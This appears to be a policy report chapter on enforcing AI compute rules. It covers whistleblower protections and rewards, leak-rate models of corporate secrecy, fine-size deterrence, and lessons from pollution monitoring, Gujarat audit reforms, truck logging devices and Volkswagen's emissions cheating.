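SB 53 and California's general labour law together give whistleblowers two levels of protection. Any employee may report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. A smaller group of "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken.

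The first level matters more for compute rules. If a large developer hides a run above 10^26 FLOP to avoid publishing a safety framework, it has broken the law, and an engineer who schedules jobs can report this even though safety is not part of their job. Protection is less certain when the company already complies with the law's other duties and keeps the extra model to itself. SB 53 does not require the company to declare the compute, so there may be no violation to report.

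The law's remedies are fairly strong on paper. According to the text in AGORA, an employee only has to show that their disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Courts can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and show the reports to their directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. That channel is suited to cases where staff deceive their leaders, because reports bypass the managers in between.

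The shift in the burden of proof is useful because companies rarely give retaliation as their reason. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues decide for themselves why the person was dismissed.

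*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that California's labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can sue for damages. It also criticises the exclusion of contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour at frontier companies and sometimes hold management roles. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This matters for compute because companies may also use contractors to install and maintain their chips.

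Another weakness is that the AI-specific protections apply only at frontier developers, and staff may not know whether their employer is one. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two such developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

Illinois copied California's whistleblower provisions, while New York's RAISE Act has none, according to DLA Piper (2026). But New York's general labour law already protects contractors and covers reports of public health dangers that break no law, so AI workers there may be better protected in some respects than those in California.

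There is no federal equivalent yet. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to committee in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three but see significant gaps in all of them.

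### Paying for information

Protection from retaliation only limits what an employee loses by reporting a violation. Under American securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million.

Congress is considering the same model for AI chips, but both the Senate and House versions cover only exports, so an engineer who reported an undeclared training run in California would get nothing. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). It passed the Senate by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026 and was then held at the desk (bill tracker wtfvote.us, *Stop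 Stealing our Chips Act*). The House version would pay 10% to 30% of any fine above $1 million that the government collects, and non-citizens could also claim (bill tracker PolicyRisk, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) proposes a whistleblower programme for unauthorised training runs. He rates such programmes as highly effective against non-state actors, including companies, but weak against states. They need no new hardware and put very little burden on anyone else. But his high rating depends on violations needing a large workforce, and he accepts that a small team in a single secure building would leave fewer potential witnesses.

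Such a programme would not work with California's current fines. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation could never exceed the $1 million at which the SEC's rewards begin. Without that minimum, the largest reward would be $300,000. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Employees with that much at stake would lose money by reporting even if the state paid them the maximum. A $300 million fine would bring a reward of $30 million to $90 million.

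### How often employees expose wrongdoing

The best evidence on whether insiders report violations comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Others, including journalists and industry regulators, exposed most of the frauds.

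Money seems to have made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, where the government is a major customer, employees can sue on its behalf over false claims and keep part of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the detected frauds there, compared with 14% in industries without such suits. Even so, exposing fraud often hurt their careers. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they lost their job, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly.

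These are shares of the frauds that came out. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds come out in normal times. The estimate is based on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look hard at the books they inherited, so the extra frauds that surfaced among these clients indicate how many usually go unnoticed.

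If employees expose 17% of the third of frauds that come to light, they expose about 6% of all frauds, or about 14% using the health-care share. This estimate is crude because it multiplies results from two different samples, but it suggests that a regulator should not expect insiders alone to reveal most violations, even if the regulator pays them.

The SEC's programme shows that rewards bring in a lot of information. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In fiscal year 2024 it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. An AI regulator would get fewer tips but would still have to separate the serious ones from the rest. The totals don't show how many of these cases the SEC would have found anyway, so the comparison between health care and other industries is better evidence that rewards work.

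Insiders might report compute violations less often than fraud because the violations are harder to recognize. A bookkeeper who enters a false sale knows it is false, but an engineer on a large training run is doing ordinary work and would recognize a violation only if they knew that the company had told the regulator something else. A legislature could easily fix this by requiring companies to publish a compute total for each model, or at least show it to their staff. The regular compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would also work, because every researcher at the company could compare the published shares with what they saw at work.

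### How secrets fail over time

The physicist David Robert Grimes offers a way to put numbers on the number of people involved. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year. If N people know it for t years and each has a yearly chance p of exposing it, the chance that it comes out is roughly

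1 − e^(−p × N × t)

Grimes estimated the leak rate, p, from secrets that eventually came out. For the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, he assumed that 30,000 people kept the secret for about six years, which gives a rate of about four in a million per person per year. He used this low figure for his main results. At that rate, a faked Moon landing known to 411,000 people would have come out within about four years.

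At the same rate, if 50 people at an AI company know about an undeclared training run for a year, the chance of exposure is only about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. About 45,000 people would have to know for the chance to reach 17%.

But four in a million is almost certainly too low for AI staff. Grimes counted all employees of the US National Security Agency, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme, and those who did know risked prison if they spoke. His case of flawed forensic testing at the FBI involved at most 500 people over six years and gives a rate 60 times higher. Corporate fraud suggests an even higher rate. Employees expose 6% of all frauds. If 50 people typically know about a fraud for two years, which is only a guess, the yearly leak rate is about 0.06% per person. With the health-care figure, it is about 0.15%.

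| Basis for the leak rate | Chance per person per year | 50 people know for a year | 500 people know for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | 0.0004% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| FBI forensic testing | 0.025% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Corporate fraud | 0.06% | 3% | 25% |
| Health-care fraud, with rewards | 0.15% | 7% | 52% |

The model's result depends far more on the leak rate than on anything else, and nobody has measured that rate at AI companies. The model also treats people as independent, but if one engineer objects, others may join in, and a team that trusts its leaders may stay silent together. Grimes used only secrets that were exposed, which biases his rates upwards, but he also counted people who knew nothing, which biases them downwards.

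Still, the table gives a rough idea of when a regulator can rely on insiders. If a violation involves hundreds of people, as a large, long-running breach of a cap on research probably would, there is a serious risk that one of them will report it. A team of 50 has a good chance of keeping a violation secret for a year at any of these rates.

### Whether AI staff would speak

AI researchers have been unusually willing to criticise their own industry. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies.

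Two years later, on 28 July 2026, staff at the leading companies published another such letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which attracted far more signatures. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 signatures. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

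The open letter is encouraging for enforcement because it shows that many potential witnesses want limits on AI development to be possible. But it is weak evidence of whether they would report their employer. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the first to sign, and OpenAI published a supportive statement, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, so signing required no defiance. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) stayed anonymous. Reporting an illegal training run to the attorney general would be much riskier than signing the letter.

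Resignations are better evidence because people who resign give something up. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of what led three senators to negotiate an AI safety bill in September 2026. The researcher and Kokotajlo both gave up or risked a great deal to warn the public. But they were warning about where the technology was heading, and nobody yet knows how AI staff would react to a concealed violation of a compute rule. A company planning a violation could also choose people unlikely to object. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices".

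#### Fewer people in the room

A violation may need fewer accomplices as AI systems take over more of the research. If a project that used to need 50 people needs five, the highest estimate in the table drops from 7% to about 0.7%. The company could also pick those five from its most loyal staff, and dismissing or reassigning the others would look like an ordinary efficiency gain.

AI agents leave more records than people do. If the company kept an agent's instructions and transcripts, an auditor with the right to see them could use them to make up for some of the lost human witnesses. But the company controls these records, so they are most useful for catching a dishonest team at a company whose leaders are honest.

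Automation is one of the better reasons to expect that domestic rules will need more measurement later than they do now. Caps on automated research are the rules most likely to require it, and also the ones a company could break with the fewest witnesses. Off-chip sensors would not depend on anyone's willingness to report violations, though they cannot show what an experiment was for.

### What a fine has to exceed

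Witnesses and meters only deter a company if something sufficiently bad follows. A company that considers nothing but money will comply when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a company would gain $50 million from an undeclared run, perhaps by releasing a product before its competitors. A fine of $1 million would not deter it even if the regulator caught every violation. A fine of $300 million would deter it once the chance of detection exceeded about 17%, because the expected fine would then be larger than the gain.

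The maximum fines in current laws fall on both sides of that gain.

| | Maximum fine | Detection needed to deter a gain of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No rate is high enough |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | No rate is high enough for a single violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | No rate is high enough for a single violation |
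| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 17% for a company with a turnover of $10 billion |

The New York figures come from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois figures from Latham & Watkins. The European Commission and Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirm the European maximum. California's legislators cut their fine from $10 million, and New York's cut theirs from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. None of the original amounts would have deterred a violation that gained $50 million either.

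Hiding a model could involve several violations, such as a missing transparency report, a false statement and a series of missing risk summaries. Even if detection were certain, California would need to prove 50 violations to cancel out a $50 million gain, and New York would need to prove 18. Both states' fines apply only to large frontier developers, so neither penalty clause covers a smaller company that fails to publish its transparency report.

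The European fine is also a weak deterrent for companies with low turnover. A developer with a turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million, however much it has raised from investors. A young company that has raised billions but sells little could find the fine worth paying.

### When better detection helps

Better detection deters violations more when fines are large. Suppose a company stands to gain $50 million from a violation, and new sensors or better audits raise the chance of detection from 10% to 30%. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost of the violation rises by $200,000, which would hardly matter to the company. With a fine of $300 million, it rises from $30 million to $90 million, and the violation would no longer be profitable.

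In California, the fine is too small to deter any violation worth tens of millions of dollars, and a legislature could raise it long before anyone could redesign a chip. Better detection would not make the fine a deterrent, but it could still help the state stop a violation or warn the public.

The gain from breaking the present laws may be much smaller than $50 million, though. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company would save little by avoiding the duty to do so. If regulators detect a third of violations, as in corporate fraud, a $1 million fine deters violations that gain a company less than about $330,000. That may be roughly proportionate for a late report.

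A European-style fine of $300 million would be far too small to enforce a cap on automated research if exceeding the cap gave a company with $10 billion in turnover a lead worth $1 billion. The fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. With a one-third chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion, or 30% of turnover. The penalty in Senators Schatz and Warner's bill, up to $250,000 per violation per day, at least grows the longer a violation continues. A year-long violation could cost a company $91 million, enough to deter one that stood to gain $50 million if the chance of detection exceeded 55%.

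A regulator can also take away the gain itself, for example by ordering the company to withdraw the model. The company then loses both the fine and the gain if the regulator catches it, so detection has to exceed

gain ÷ (gain + fine)

If a violation gains $1 billion and the fine is $300 million, the chance of detection must be at least 77% to deter it. That is far above the third of frauds that come to light, and reaching it would probably take both good witnesses and good measurement. For a gain of $50 million and a fine of $1 million, the minimum is 98%. These figures assume that the regulator can undo the gain. It can order a model off the market, but researchers remember what they learned from training it.

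These calculations are also too simple because they consider only the chance of detection, while the expected penalty also depends on whether the regulator can prove the violation and how large a fine it imposes. If the regulator discovers 40% of violations, proves half of those and on average imposes half the maximum fine, the expected penalty is 10% of the maximum. A count signed by the chip could help with proof as well as discovery, since a company's lawyers can attack a former employee's memory or motives more easily than a signed record. This is an advantage of hardware mechanisms, though cloud invoices and authentic job logs would often serve the same purpose.

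### Managers and reputations

Fining a company may not deter the person who decides to break the rule. A manager who expects a promotion for a better model keeps most of the benefit, while shareholders pay the fine. The penalty clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the developer and set no fines for individual managers.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud, offers a stronger model. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule for compute reports would work against both kinds of insider evasion. Leaders who planned a deception would risk prison, and honest leaders would make each team sign for its own figures, so a specific person would be responsible for any false label.

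Everyone who has signed a false figure has a reason to keep quiet. Competition authorities deal with this problem in price-fixing cartels by promising immunity to the first member that confesses. An AI regulator could make the same offer to employees. This would be especially useful in a small team, where each member would have to wonder whether another had already confessed.

A company may also lose customers, investors and staff when a violation becomes public. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that when companies were caught misstating their accounts, their reputational losses were more than seven times their legal penalties. If the same were true of AI companies, the total deterrent would be much larger than the statutory fines. With a one-third chance of detection, a total loss of $150 million is enough to deter a violation that would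 gain a company $50 million. For a company worth $100 billion, that loss is only 0.15% of its value.

But companies that misstate their accounts deceive their own investors, who have an obvious reason to trust them less. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental law lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, so the loss of reputation was negligible. An undeclared training run is probably closer to pollution than to misstated accounts, because the risk falls mostly on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Some customers might even welcome the stronger model.

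AI companies depend more than most on staff who care about safety, and some of them would leave after a serious deception, but only if they heard about it. California keeps employees' reports out of the public records, and the attorney general's yearly summaries of them, due from January 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated. This protects the people who report, but it also means the company's reputation suffers only if the state sues or somebody tells the press.

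## What other industries show about automatic measurement

Nobody has yet caught an AI company hiding a training run, so any estimate of how well witnesses, auditors or meters would work is partly guesswork. There is more evidence from air pollution and road transport, where some regulators replaced human reports with instruments, others kept the reports but changed the auditors' incentives, and economists measured the effects. These regulators could also punish the people they measured, so their experience is closer to domestic AI regulation than arms control is.

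### Replacing manual reports with monitors

For years, China's central government relied on local officials to collect and report data on air pollution in their cities, though the officials had an obvious interest in reporting low numbers. The government then switched cities to automatic monitors as part of its campaign against pollution.

Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days, which allowed *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) to measure how wrong the old figures had been. The paper made 654 separate comparisons of reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the switch, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Starting up a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported levels that day must come from the reporting.

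Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed at the higher level. If the automatic readings are right, the manual figures had been about 26% too low. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had misled them about the risk.

This is strong evidence that a device can correct false reports of a simple physical quantity. But the switch removed careless measurement as well as deliberate falsification, and the 35% reflects both. The study also compares the monitors only with the system they replaced, so it can't show how much the manual reports would have improved if the government had supervised the officials properly.

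Automation may not have ended misreporting either. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* compares local governments' figures for finer particles with the US embassy's readings from 2015 to 2017, when the monitors were already automatic. This comparison is possible only where the embassy has a monitor, so it can't show how common misreporting was across the country.

### Changing who pays the auditor

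Gujarat, a state in western India, tried to get honest figures without new devices. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, usually at a price below the cost of taking the measurements.

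Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants in the other group paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
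3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, which showed how much the auditors there were making up. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

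| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29 of every 100 readings under the old system and about 5 under the reform, a drop of roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly at the reformed plants than at the others, so the drop was not due to better auditors taking part.

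The plants then polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Honest audits would presumably have had much less effect if the worst penalty had been a fine that was small compared with the gain from a violation, as California's is for a large AI developer.

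The experiment does not show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise the payments. The reform also did not increase participation. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, although the state could legally close them for it.

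The most useful result for AI is that the formal safeguards achieved little while plants still chose and paid their auditors, as the companies that signed the White House accord will. It is unclear whether reformed audits would do as well as devices, because neither study tested both approaches in the same place. Their percentages are not comparable either, since the Chinese study measured average concentrations and the Gujarat experiment measured false passes.

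### Moving the offence elsewhere

American truck drivers must rest after a set number of working hours. They used to record those hours in paper logbooks, which were fairly easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all have needed an electronic logging device that tracks their driving time automatically. Regulators enforced the rule lightly at first and strictly from April 2018.

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) studied the mandate's effects by comparing small carriers with eight large ones before and after it took effect. The small carriers had mostly waited until the deadline to install the devices, while the large ones had installed them years earlier. Anything that affected the whole industry in 2018 should therefore have shown up in the large carriers' data too. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally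 recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

The devices clearly improved compliance with the rule they measured. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of working-hours limits. Material Handling & Logistics' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% shortly after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. So the devices achieved more once officials began to punish drivers who broke the rule. *Property Rights Restrictions and Self-Employed Workers*, which uses exempt drivers for comparison, also finds that the mandate reduced major violations.

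Road safety did not improve in the same way. The government had expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Instead, crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. In their paper's abstract, Scott and colleagues conclude more cautiously that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' and may have risen. Elking (2022) separately found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths.

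The likely reason is that drivers who could no longer drive longer than allowed tried to cover the same distance in less time. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% among single-truck carriers. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people who are monitored more closely for one offence commit more of another. Tiredness is also less strongly linked to fatal truck crashes than dangerous driving is, so even a modest shift from tired driving to dangerous driving could cancel out the benefit.

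An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the increase in speeding. He says carriers often bought systems that also recorded speed, and that drivers slowed down once their managers could see it. Both accounts could be right, because an owner-operator has no manager to look at the data. The study is also limited because it includes only five months of strict enforcement, and because businesses with one truck differ from the largest carriers in many ways besides their logging devices.

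### When the regulated company controls the device

Carriers choose their own logging devices, and until recently manufacturers certified those devices themselves. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) acknowledged that self-certification allowed noncompliant devices onto its official list and let revoked ones return. A carrier that wanted a noncompliant device could therefore shop for one, much as the plants in Gujarat shopped for lenient auditors.

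The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had revoked 308 electronic logging devices (ELDs) by the time it announced a stricter approval process in December 2025. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT’s New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* quotes roadside inspectors who met log fraud "every shift, at least once or twice". It also describes a truck that killed three people in Virginia while its operator used a fraudulent "ghost driver" scheme. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs*, federal crash investigators had warned the agency to tighten its requirements so that carriers and drivers could not create false logs.

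In November 2026 the agency removed another 133 devices as part of a campaign against fraud (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Cracking down on fraud*). It had never removed so many at once, according to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026). The underlying faults may remain, however. Researchers quoted in *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) say dozens of registered devices may run on the same software, so a problem can survive under another brand.

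Fleets cited for tampering with their electronic logging devices have a 56% higher crash rate, according to a report by an alliance of roadside inspectors (cited in FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, 2026). The report draws on inspections from 2026 and two years of crash records (FleetOwner, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations*, 2026). The extra crashes may have other causes, since a carrier that falsifies its logs is probably careless in other ways too. If so, the devices work worst on the carriers that regulators most need to watch.

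#### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen had even more control, because it wrote the software in the cars that regulators tested. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers, following a published driving pattern. The instruments worked properly, but Volkswagen admitted in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice that the car's software recognised the official test and turned the emissions controls up to pass it. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

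Many insiders knew about the software. Engineers objected to it in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers told two senior supervisors that the software was probably damaging customers' cars, and the supervisors told them to destroy the document that explained how it worked. None of the objections in the statement of facts reached a regulator before August 2015.

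About 40 employees later deleted documents related to the case. If roughly that many knew the secret for nine years, the leak rate for ordinary corporate fraud implies only a 19% chance that one of them would have exposed it.

The scheme began to fail when researchers at West Virginia University tested three cars in normal driving on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two of the cars emitted up to about 40 times the limit, and Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. The researchers did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, and the software did not detect their tests because it was designed to recognise the official one.

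A good measurement was still not enough, because Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. In April 2014, employees showed a supervisor how large the fines could be if regulators discovered the software, and the concealment continued. Large fines may deter companies from breaking the rules, but they also give a company that is already breaking them more reason to hide it.

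The regulators then threatened not to certify the next year's models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told Californian officials that the cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory. The company formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Exposing it had taken an outside measurement, the power to block sales and an insider willing to talk, though the insider came forward only after the other two had put the company under pressure.

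One famous case shows that an accurate instrument can give a misleading result if the company knows when the measurement happens and controls what the machine does then. A single case can't show how often companies deceive official tests, because nobody hears about the deceptions that succeed.

### A few companies with a million chips each

The American logging rule covers millions of drivers, and Gujarat's regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. No agency could watch so many people or sites in person, which is a large part of why automatic devices are attractive there. Frontier AI rules apply to only a few companies, and a government could keep auditors permanently inside each one, so it has less need for devices. AI companies also already keep electronic records of their computing jobs, so a meter would not replace anything as unreliable as a paper logbook.

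The Gujarat reforms would be cheap to copy at this scale. If six companies each published a compute report every two weeks, as one proposal for AI compute audits suggests, there would be 156 reports a year. A second team that rechecked one in five, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would examine about 31. A levy on the companies could pay both teams, and a regulator could assign them.

However, each undetected violation matters more when there are only a few companies. Pollution harms people through its total amount, so a reform that removes 80% of false reports does a lot of good even though 20% remain. If 5% of the 156 compute reports were still false, as with the readings in Gujarat, there would be about eight false reports a year. That might be tolerable under a law that only requires transparency reports, but if a rule required approval before a large training run, one of the eight could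 conceal the run that the rule was meant to prevent. For rules of that kind, the small number of companies is a reason to add independent measurement to good audits.

A regulator that oversees only a few companies also can't rely on a useful statistical test. In Gujarat, auditors' false reporting was exposed because so many of their readings fell just below the limit. If developers declared totals just under 10^26 FLOP for three AI models in one year, this would look suspicious, but they might have planned their runs to stay below the threshold, which is legal. Duflo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity and needed the repeated measurements to resolve it. With so few models, a regulator would have to investigate each one.

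### Which quantities a meter could settle

A monitor can replace a dishonest report when everyone agrees on what it should measure. Particle concentrations and hours of driving are fairly easy to define. Among the things AI rules cover, the closest to these are chip-hours, power use, and whether a data centre that a company has declared as serving customers is training a model. The Chinese result supports using devices to check all three, provided that someone other than the company receives the readings.

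Evidence from other industries offers little support for trying to meter research that advances a model's capabilities, because developers and regulators would first have to agree on which projects count. Without a clear definition, audit reforms like Gujarat's would also work less well for AI. In Gujarat, a large gap between the auditor's reading and the engineers' was good evidence of a false report, because both had measured the same chimney with the same method. But two honest AI auditors could classify the same experiment differently, and paying them to agree might teach them to predict each other's judgement instead of classifying the experiment accurately. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples and paying for accuracy only in clear cases.

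Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, as driving hours are a proxy for tiredness, so the experience with trucks is also a warning about measuring compute. A company under a strict meter would still want a better model, and could try to get more out of each operation, as Anthropic did with its 2026 models. This is not an offence, but it would make an accurate count less useful.

More worryingly, companies might cut back on useful work. If safety tests counted towards a cap on research compute, a company under competitive pressure might run fewer of them, much as drivers made up for lost time by speeding. A legislature could exempt safety tests, but auditors would then need to check that projects labelled as safety tests really were, so a meter can add to auditors' work as well as reduce it.

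### Who holds the instrument

An AI company that wanted to falsify its own meter readings would have far more skilled programmers than a trucking firm, and it already controls the software that assigns work to its chips. But most AI companies do not make their own chips, so a reading signed with Nvidia's key would be more independent than the emissions software that Volkswagen wrote for its own cars. An outside laboratory would have to examine the meter at a company like Google, which designs chips and also trains frontier models on them.

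AI chips also come in far fewer kinds than logging devices, so thorough testing before approval would be manageable. FMCSA relied on manufacturers' own certificates for eight years and is still removing devices it should never have listed. A government that requires meters on AI chips could avoid this by paying for the tests itself and repeating them on chips in use.

AI regulators face a harder problem because outsiders can measure very little without the company's permission. West Virginia University could test an ordinary car on the road, and the US embassy could put a monitor on its own roof, but nobody can count a data centre's operations from outside the building. This strengthens the case for an instrument inside, because a second auditor who only rereads the company's job logs would repeat any error in them. The engineers in Gujarat took measurements at the chimney instead of relying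 on the plant's paperwork. Current sensors on a random sample of an AI company's chips would serve a similar purpose.

The instrument does not have to be part of the chip, since the road tests and the engineers' repeated readings did not require redesigning the car or the factory. Built-in meters could take readings continuously, which would prevent a company from behaving well only during inspections, but unannounced visits would provide some of the same protection.

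Some companies may want meters for their own purposes. Large carriers installed logging devices years before the law required them, presumably to keep track of their drivers. The leaders of an AI company might likewise want signed readings to check on their own research teams.

The benefit of any device depends on how often AI companies would report false figures, which nobody knows. In China and Gujarat the existing reports were badly wrong, so there was a lot to correct. Meters would add much less if AI companies' reports were mostly accurate. A regulator could find out fairly cheaply by taking a sample of reports, independently measuring the same things again and comparing the figures, as Duflo and colleagues did with the plants under the old system.

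## Whether regulators have the skill to enforce with or without hardware

A regulator needs staff who understand AI data centres well enough to know what to check, whether it relies on audits or hardware mechanisms. Supporters of hardware mechanisms doubt that governments have enough such staff, and they are largely right. They argue that signed readings from chips would let a weak regulator enforce rules that it could not enforce through audits. It is less clear that chips would relieve the shortage, because somebody still has to approve the chip's design, guard its keys and interpret its alarms.

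### Small offices and large companies

The European Commission probably has the largest team. When it set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but only two of the Office's five units dealt with regulation and safety. The others promoted research and the use of AI. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

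In June 2026 Europe also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, so it could report a model whose developer had not disclosed crossing 10^25 FLOP. But to see a company's records, the panel has to persuade the Commission to request them.

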